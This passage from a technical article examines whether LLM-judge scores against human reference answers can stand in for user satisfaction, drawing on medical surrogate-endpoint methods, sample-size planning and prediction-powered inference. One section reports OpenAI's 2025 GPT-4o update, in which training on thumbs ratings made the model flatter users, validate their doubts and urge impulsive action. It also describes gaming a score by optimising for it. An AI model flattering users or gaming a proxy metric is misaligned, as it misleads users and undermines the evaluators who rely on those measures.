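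Rechecking the link between scores and satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem. After the update, matching answers still satisfy 20 percentage points more users than the others, about the same gap as before, and the odds ratio falls only from 3 to 2.7. Both figures come from comparing answers within a single version, where all the answers are equally curt. They help the team predict which answers users will like, but can't show whether users like the new version more than the old one.

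### When a score can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if it "captures" any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. In symbols,

Y ⊥ T | S

where Y is the outcome, T the treatment, S the surrogate, and ⊥ means "is independent of". For the help desk, Y is satisfaction, T is the version of the assistant and S is the closeness score. Among answers with the same score, users should be equally satisfied with both versions. The curt update breaks this condition, because satisfaction with matching answers drops from 86% to 80%.

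Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use Prentice's condition to predict effects that nobody has measured yet. Their method has three steps:

1. In past data, calculate the average outcome for each value of the surrogate. This average is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, give each person the index value that goes with their surrogate.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

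The help desk's index is 86% for a match and 67% for no match, so the method predicts the two-point gain in the table. The method can also combine several surrogates and allow for differences between users.

The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the treated and untreated groups are alike once researchers adjust for known differences. Random assignment ensures this. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition. The third, comparability, is that the surrogate and the outcome have the same relationship in the past data as in the new experiment.

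Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed welfare recipients for nine years. They learned the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, then predicted the long-term effect in Riverside from the first six quarters of data. The predictions came close to the measured effects, and for employment the standard error was 35% smaller. This was a favourable case because the surrogates included early measurements of the outcome itself, and people with a job after a year are more likely to have one later. A closeness score doesn't measure satisfaction directly, so there is less reason to expect it to capture everything that matters to users.

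Using several surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges its adverts by clicks. People who click on an informative advert are probably more likely to buy, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring time spent on the website as well would probably reduce the error. A help desk could score tone as well as closeness to the human reference, which might have caught the curt update.

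A team can test Prentice's condition if it has the version, score and outcome for each answer. After releasing an update, the help desk could compare users' ratings of old and new answers with matching scores, though only among users who choose to rate. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran a related check on five versions of a chatbot. They estimated the relation between a cheap judge's scores and GPT-5's grades for one version, then tested whether it held for the other four. It held for a near-copy, a premium model and a version with a new prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful version, the predicted grades were 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome was another model's grade, not user satisfaction, but the result suggests that the relation between a score and an outcome can hold after ordinary changes and fail badly after an unusual one.

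Before release, the team has no ratings of the new version and must rely on assumptions, but it can work out how much an error in them would matter. Athey and colleagues show how to bound the error if there is a limit to how far the treatment can change the outcome at any given value of the surrogate, which here is the judge's score. If the help desk's team is confident that a new style can't move satisfaction by more than three points among answers with the same score, its predicted gain of two points becomes a range from a loss of one to a gain of five.

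### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call a case like the curt update a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical example. Patients with more ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, were more likely to die of heart disease. A new drug won approval because it reduced these arrhythmias, but later trials showed that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

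To guard against such mistakes, medical researchers check surrogates at two levels. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many randomised trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers often measure trial-level surrogacy with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome explained by effects on the surrogate.

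*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows how much patient-level and trial-level associations can differ. Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and some of them have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, this group had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other serious events than the remaining patients. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so how many more patients a treatment cleared of cancer barely predicted how well it prevented those events.

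Another breast cancer surrogate, the time patients lived without the disease, was closely related to overall survival at both the patient and trial levels. In eight trials of treatment after surgery, the patient-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can work for individuals and fail for treatments, and each has a counterpart at the help desk:

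- **The treatment affects the outcome directly.** A drug may have lethal side effects, and an update may make the assistant curt.
- **Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome.** Low-risk patients tend to do well on both, as answers to easy questions do at the help desk.
- **People react to the surrogate.** Doctors may give stronger drugs to patients whose cancer remains, which can cancel out the advantage of a better first treatment. If a help desk passes low-scoring answers to human agents, users of a worse version may end up just as satisfied.

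A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome when circumstances change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease progressed once predicted treatments' effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, when patients had more treatments available after progression, R² was 0.46. If a team measured how scores relate to satisfaction on last year's assistant, that relation may also no longer hold.

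Organisations that advise health systems on which treatments to fund give trial-level evidence the most weight, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. The usual check of a judge against thumbs ratings is closer to individual-level evidence.

Schultzberg (2026) applies the same distinction to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treating each update as a trial, and proves that neither Prentice's condition nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. Suppose answers closer to the reference please one shop's customers and annoy another's. The score could capture the whole effect of an update within each shop, but a higher score wouldn't predict whether users become happier across shops. Conversely, if every update that brings answers closer to the reference also makes the assistant proportionally faster, the score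 could predict satisfaction well across updates even though users are partly reacting to speed.

### From individual answers to whole systems

Correlations are usually higher between averages than between scores for individual answers. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) measured both on questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Llama 3.3 70B marked models' answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with references written by native speakers, and paid annotators judged the same answers.

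| Measure | Correlation across answers | Correlation across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama judge, text questions | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama judge, questions about images | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE, text questions | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The columns use different kinds of correlation, but much of the gap probably arises because random errors cancel out in an average. Even ROUGE, which only counts shared words, ranks the models fairly well. Ranking them was also easy because there were only about five models of each type and they differed greatly in accuracy. On Czech text questions, for instance, the judge marked 60% of the best open model's answers correct and 23% of the weakest one's. Detecting whether an update has improved an assistant by two points is much harder.

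Averaging doesn't help if the score and the outcome measure different things. The annotators in *CUS-QA* had nearly the same task as the judge, because both judged correctness against the same references. Users of a film recommender have a different task. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) used 467 conversations between people and nine conversational film recommenders, after which users said whether they were satisfied or frustrated.

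A standard score for these systems, Recall@1, checks whether the top recommendation is the film listed as correct for a recorded conversation. Like a closeness score, it compares the system's output with a reference. The rankings of the eight systems by Recall@1 and by satisfaction had a Kendall's tau of 0.07. This means they agreed on the order of about 15 pairs of systems and disagreed on 13, which is barely better than chance.

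The likely reason is that someone who wants a film for the evening would be happy with many films, but the reference usually names only one. The same problem made the offline printer example hard to score. The result is still uncertain because the Recall@1 scores came from an earlier study with different conversations and weren't available for the ninth system. Each system also had only 42 to 61 conversations with users.

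Bernard and Balog's own measure did much better. It divides the number of recommendations the user accepted by the length of the conversation, and it put 32 of the 36 pairs in the same order as satisfaction (tau = 0.78). It had an advantage over Recall@1 because the researchers calculated it from the same conversations that users had judged. A team can't use this measure to score a new version until someone has talked to that version.

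### What happens across updates

Ranking different systems doesn't test whether a change in the score predicts a change in satisfaction when a team updates one system. Comparing the 11 versions of Nubank's assistant is a more direct test, and the results are encouraging, but 11 versions are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

Schultzberg had more cases, but they were headlines, not chatbot answers. The website Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Across 183 headline changes, the effect on this rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after correcting for noise.

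Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The rating and the clicks measured different things, and a headline that gives away the story may leave less reason to click. Schultzberg presents the case as an illustration, and it doesn't show that judges generally fail. A judge that rated how tempting the headlines were might have done better.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used data from the same website to test language models as stand-ins for readers. The models' raw responses showed only 39% of the effect that headlines had on people. Calibrating the responses to human data closed the gap, but a team testing a new update has no human data on that update, so it has to assume that the old calibration still applies.

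Even a fairly strong relation between the score and the true outcome doesn't settle most release decisions. Schultzberg gives an invented example of a support assistant for which R² is 0.6. The team wants at most a 10% risk that an update released without a live test fails to improve the true outcome. It could then release the 14% of updates that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject another 6% for low scores, but it would still need to test the remaining 80% with users.

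The measured score can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose an update raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers and fails 95% of its bad ones. If it is equally accurate on the new version, the measured gain is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. But if it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because it penalizes their style, the measured score is 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points lower, and the team sees a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. Self-preference could produce the opposite error if the new version uses the same model as the judge.

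### Amazon's surrogate index

Zhao and colleagues used a surrogate index to estimate how an update to Amazon's chatbot affected thumbs ratings. Their surrogates were the six reference-free metrics, so the study doesn't test closeness scores, but it relies on the same assumptions. The update combined general improvements with extra source articles for one group of questions, called Theme 1.

The direct estimate of the effect compares ratings of the old and new versions, after adjusting for characteristics such as how long the user had worked at the company. The surrogate estimate uses the metrics to predict ratings for a much larger set of answers, most of them unrated.

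| Questions | Direct estimate (95% interval) | Surrogate estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme 1 | −0.362 (−0.466 to −0.259) | −0.029 (−0.056 to −0.002) |
| All questions | +0.164 (+0.041 to +0.286) | −0.059 (−0.090 to −0.027) |

For Theme 1, both estimates show a decline, which Zhao and colleagues treat as support for the method, but the direct estimate is about 12 times as large as the other. For all questions, both estimates are statistically significant but have opposite signs.

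Zhao and colleagues blame selection bias in the direct estimate, since the surrogate estimate also covers answers that nobody rated. This may be part of the explanation, but the index came from ratings by the same volunteers. It can adjust for rated and unrated answers having different metrics, but not for raters and non-raters reacting differently to answers with the same metrics. The comparability assumption rules out that difference without evidence.

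The surrogacy assumption may also have failed. Zhao and colleagues argue that it holds because a new version affects users only through the observable qualities of its answers. That is plausible if all those qualities are measured, but their six metrics mainly cover relevance, coverage and support from sources. If the new version was friendlier or easier to read, ratings could have risen while the metrics fell, and the direct estimate would then have the right sign. They had the version, metrics and rating for some answers, so they could have checked whether ratings differed between versions among answers with similar metrics, but they don't report doing so.

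The small surrogate estimates also have a simpler explanation. If the metrics predict ratings only weakly, the index predicts nearly the same rating for every answer, so any change in the average prediction will be small, with or without selection bias.

There are too few ratings to tell whether users were happier. The unadjusted share of thumbs-up fell from 17% in February (10 of 58 ratings) to 15% in March (31 of 212), with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the change. The direct estimate is instead positive, at +0.164, probably because of the adjustments and because it uses only 134 of the rated answers, from a sample stratified by theme.

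Amazon also didn't assign the versions at random. Zhao and colleagues compared one month with the next and argued that the assignment was as good as random because users couldn't choose their version. But the number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between the two months. If many new users arrived in March with different problems, both the metrics and the ratings could have changed even without the update. So it is unclear whether the update made users more or less satisfied overall.

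Zhao and colleagues then used the index to predict the effect of the next revision, which no user had seen. The predicted gain was 0.029 across all questions, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.054. They give no later ratings that would show whether the gain appeared.

### Optimising for either measure

A score can stop predicting satisfaction because a team tries to raise it. Athey and colleagues compare this with teaching to the test, where pupils' marks improve more than their long-term prospects. If the shoe shop's team scores answers by F1, it can raise the score by removing every fact that isn't in the reference, including that returns are free. The referral-programme assistant that copied operators' templates but closed fewer conversations may be another example.

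If the team releases high-scoring updates immediately and tests only doubtful ones on users, it no longer learns how much the high-scoring updates changed satisfaction. Schultzberg points out that the relation between score and satisfaction could then break down for those updates while the remaining tests look normal.

Optimising for thumbs ratings has its own risks, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

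This kind of training uses several reward signals to rate the model's responses and makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

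OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally gave positive results before the release. The small group of users in the A/B tests also seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The agreement between the offline evaluations and the A/B tests was weaker evidence than it seemed. None of the offline evaluations used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up. More thumbs-up in the test could therefore mean that the model had become better at pleasing people without becoming more useful. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of its offline evaluations used references, but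 a closeness score could have missed the problem too, since judges usually don't score tone and an answer can include every fact in the reference and still flatter the user. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

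## How should the validation be designed?

### State the claim

A team should first write down what it wants the closeness score to do, because different uses need different evidence. The team needs ratings of one version of the assistant to claim that answers matching the human reference get more thumbs-up than other answers on the same topic, and ratings of several versions to claim that satisfaction rises with the score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also advises keeping these two kinds of claim apart, since comparisons between models go wrong more easily than estimates for one model.

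The claim should include a threshold below which the score counts as having failed. The help desk might decide that the score is useful only if, within topics, the share of satisfied users is at least 10 percentage points higher for matching answers than for non-matching ones. Without a threshold, almost any result can look like success, since with 1,000 ratings even a weak correlation (a phi of 0.07) is statistically significant.

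### Ask a random sample of users

The team then picks answers at random, as users receive them, and asks those users for a thumbs rating. It should ask each user only once, so that the ratings are independent.

Some users won't reply. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) explains that the error this causes grows when fewer people respond and when respondents differ more from non-respondents. Suppose 85% of respondents are satisfied but only 75% of non-respondents are. The survey overstates satisfaction by 8 points if 20% respond, and by 4 points if 60% respond. Reminding people who were already invited therefore helps more than inviting extra people.

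The voluntary ratings are still useful, because comparing them with the survey shows whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to click. If the survey finds that 80% of help-desk users are satisfied, the odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1. The 300 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down ratings give odds of 3 to 1, so dissatisfied users were 1.33 times as likely to click. The team should calculate this ratio separately for matching and non-matching answers. In the example it is 1.33 for both, so the voluntary ratings give the right odds ratio. If the two ratios clearly differ, the team should rely on the survey alone.

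### Write the references and fix the judge

Experts write a reference for each sampled question without seeing the assistant's answer or its rating. Ideally, a second expert also writes references for perhaps 50 of the same questions. If the scores change a lot with the second set, they depend heavily on who wrote the references.

The team should settle the judge's model, prompt, scale and pass mark before anyone compares its scores with the survey ratings. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt spoils the test, because the judge then fits those particular answers. The voluntary ratings are convenient for tuning the judge. Ryan and colleagues needed only about 80 pieces of feedback to develop their criteria.

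### Collect enough ratings

The number of ratings depends on whether the team wants to detect a link or measure it. Power is the chance that a test finds a link of a given size if the link exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level,

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

where z is the correlation after Fisher's conversion, which turns 0.2 into 0.203. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes per reference.

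| Goal | Independent ratings | Expert time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect a correlation of 0.2 | 194 | 32 hours |
| Detect a correlation of 0.1 | 783 | 131 hours |
| Measure a correlation of about 0.2 to within 0.05 | about 1,400 | about 236 hours |

A team that stops at 194 ratings and finds a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.33. That is enough to show that a link exists, but not to show whether it is strong enough to use. If one user in five responds, the team has to invite about 970 users to reach the first goal and 7,000 to reach the last.

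### Compare the judge with simple rivals

A correlation of 0.2 means little until the team knows what a cheaper method would achieve on the same answers.

| Rival | What it means if the rival does as well |
| --- | --- |
| Always predicting thumbs-up | The score doesn't help to predict ratings |
| Answer length | The judge may mostly be reacting to length |
| Embedding similarity | A language model isn't needed to compare the texts |
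| Reference-free judge | The references don't help to predict ratings |

For the first rival, the team should compare AUC rather than agreement, so the score has to beat 0.5.

Simple methods sometimes do better than a language-model judge. Ryan and colleagues tried 19 existing metrics on code suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected, and used separate data to pick the best one. It reached a Kendall's tau of 0.14, while two plain judges reached 0.07 and 0.03. On product descriptions with thumbs ratings, the best existing metric reached 0.19, between the two judges' 0.16 and 0.27.

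For a team that pays experts to write references, the most important comparison is with the reference-free judge. If both judges predict thumbs ratings about equally well, the team can put both scores into one logistic regression and see whether the closeness score still improves the prediction.

### Find out how predictable the ratings are

Users may disagree so much that no score could predict their ratings well. To check, the team needs two human ratings of the same answers. It can show an answer to a second user who asked the same question, or ask the first user again a week later. If the judge knows nothing about the person asking, the second user's rating is the fairer comparison because it reflects differences in taste between users.

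A judge can agree with users' ratings more closely than two users agree with each other, so agreement between humans is not the upper limit it is often taken to be. By Spearman's formula, if two users' ratings correlate at 0.25, a perfect score would correlate with single ratings at √0.25 = 0.5. The help desk's phi of 0.23 would then be almost half of what any judge could achieve.

Expert labels show why the second human rating matters. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the kappa between a judge and an expert was only 0.52, but the kappa between that expert and a second one was just 0.54. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), the kappa between two people was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. That comparison used only 30 items, so the judge's higher agreement could easily be due to chance.

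In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal test. They take at least three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's label and check whether agreement falls. By default, a judge passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of judge-dataset pairs, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. The test suits expert grades better than thumbs ratings, since three users seldom rate the same answer.

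### Report by topic and on later data

The team should report the link between scores and thumbs ratings within each topic as well as overall, since mixing topics can create or hide a link. The sample sizes above apply to each topic separately, so 194 ratings spread over ten topics are too few to show which topics the score works for. The team may have to settle for three or four broad topics and say that it doesn't know whether the score works for the rest.

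The final figures should come from answers that were not used to choose the judge, the topics or the pass mark. Ideally, these answers should also be more recent. For example, if those choices were based on a random half of March's ratings, the other half would reflect the same month's users and problems. Using April's ratings instead would also test whether the link between the judge's scores and users' ratings lasts.

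### Compare several versions at random

If the team wants to use the score to approve updates, it must also assign users at random to different versions, because it can't detect an effect like that of the curt update from ratings of a single version. The versions should differ in style as well as accuracy, because almost any sensible score would look good on versions that differed only in accuracy.

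These experiments need many ratings. Detecting a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 82% with 80% power takes about 6,000 ratings per version, while detecting a rise to 85% takes about 900. The rated answers don't need their own references, since the team can score each version on a fixed set of test questions. Each pair of versions gives only one comparison between a change in score and a change in satisfaction, so evidence accumulates slowly over many updates.

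### Repeat the check after changes

If the team replaces the judge or corrects the references, it can rescore the stored answers and compare the new scores with the old ratings. If the assistant changes, the team needs new ratings. Fiedler shows that even an unchanged judge can perform very differently on another model's answers. He tested Mistral Large as a judge on biology questions and measured its performance with Youden's J, which is sensitivity (the share of correct answers the judge accepts) plus specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) minus 1. J is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

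Users can also change, so Morandi and Viswanathan propose recalibrating when the mix of topics shifts, when satisfaction within a topic changes, or when many questions fit no known topic. They haven't tested how often these triggers raise false alarms, so it makes sense to also set a fixed date for the next check.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A team may also want to estimate what share of users are satisfied from the judge's scores. It can't simply report the share of matches, because some satisfied users get non-matching answers and some dissatisfied users get matching ones. Here sensitivity is the share of satisfied users whose answers match, and specificity is the share of dissatisfied users whose answers don't. If q is the share of satisfied users,

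share of matches = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for q gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

q = (share of matches + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the help-desk example, 70% of answers match, sensitivity is 6,000/8,000 = 0.75, and specificity is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The estimate is (0.70 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.20/0.25 = 80%, which is correct.

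But the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample. If it gets 0.70 for sensitivity instead of 0.75, the estimate becomes 0.20/0.20 = 100%. If it gets 0.80, the estimate falls to 67%. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by 0.25 makes small errors four times as large.

With 400 randomly sampled ratings, the corrected estimate has a 95% interval from about 62% to 98%. Using the same 400 ratings without the judge gives an interval from 76% to 84%. The corrected estimate is much less precise, even though it also uses the judge's scores for all 10,000 answers.

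Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction. But on votes from Chatbot Arena, they also found that the corrected estimate was no more precise than human votes alone for any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, it was more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, if 80% of users are satisfied, the correction is worth using only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity, assumed equal, are at least about 0.89.

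Lee and colleagues prefer this method because it still works when the satisfaction rate changes, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption is plausible when a judge tries to detect the same errors as an expert, but much less so when closeness to the reference is used to estimate satisfaction, because a better answer can cause a user to be satisfied. When the curt update raised the share of matches to 80%, the old error rates would have given an estimate of (0.80 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.25 = 120% satisfied, compared with a true figure of 76%.

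Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can also reverse their comparison. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as judge, correcting with shared error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, and the 95% interval excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that needs no assumptions about how the judge makes errors. It uses the human ratings to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error:

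estimate = average score of all answers + average of (rating − score) for the rated answers

Suppose that in the help desk's random sample of 400, 81% of users are satisfied and 74% of answers match, while 70% of all 10,000 answers match. The estimate of overall satisfaction is 0.70 + (0.81 − 0.74) = 0.77, or 77%. Matching answers are overrepresented in the sample, so the 81% should be lowered, but 4 points is too much because the satisfaction rate is only about 19 percentage points higher for matching answers than for the others.

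A later version, called PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ, that it estimates from the data:

estimate = 0.81 + λ × (0.70 − 0.74)

With λ = 0.19, the estimate is 80.2%. If the scores are unrelated to the ratings, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is just the average human rating. A weak judge therefore does little harm to this estimate, but it makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate unstable.

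*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49) to correct the judge. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 with PPI++. However, those 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so these judges didn't save any human work.

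How much a judge can save depends on ρ², the square of its correlation with the human ratings. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human ratings that the combined data are worth:

effective ratings = rated answers / (1 − ρ² × (1 − rated answers / all answers))

For the help desk, ρ² is 0.05, so scoring 10,000 answers against references makes 400 ratings only as informative as 400 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.96), or about 420. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2. Claude's kappa of 0.27 with Trendyol shoppers corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.07.

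The method is much more useful when experts supply the human grades. The correlation of 0.80 that *Judge's Verdict* requires gives a ρ² of 0.64, so one expert grade can add as much precision as almost three would without a judge. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates that with a ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge scores, 65 human ratings are as precise as 200 without a judge. Kim also suggests collecting more human ratings on topics where the judge predicts them poorly, though this reduced the total number of human ratings needed by at most 13% in the cases she examined.

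Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of ratings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of having a rating depends on the rating itself, every method tested gives a biased estimate. A team therefore can't use voluntary thumbs clicks to correct the judge. It also can't reuse the ratings it used to tune the judge, because the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

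Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs its scores corrected when the team compares versions. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw yes/no scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could show a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even a slight bias towards one version can cause this, so Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human ratings for each version to correct for it.
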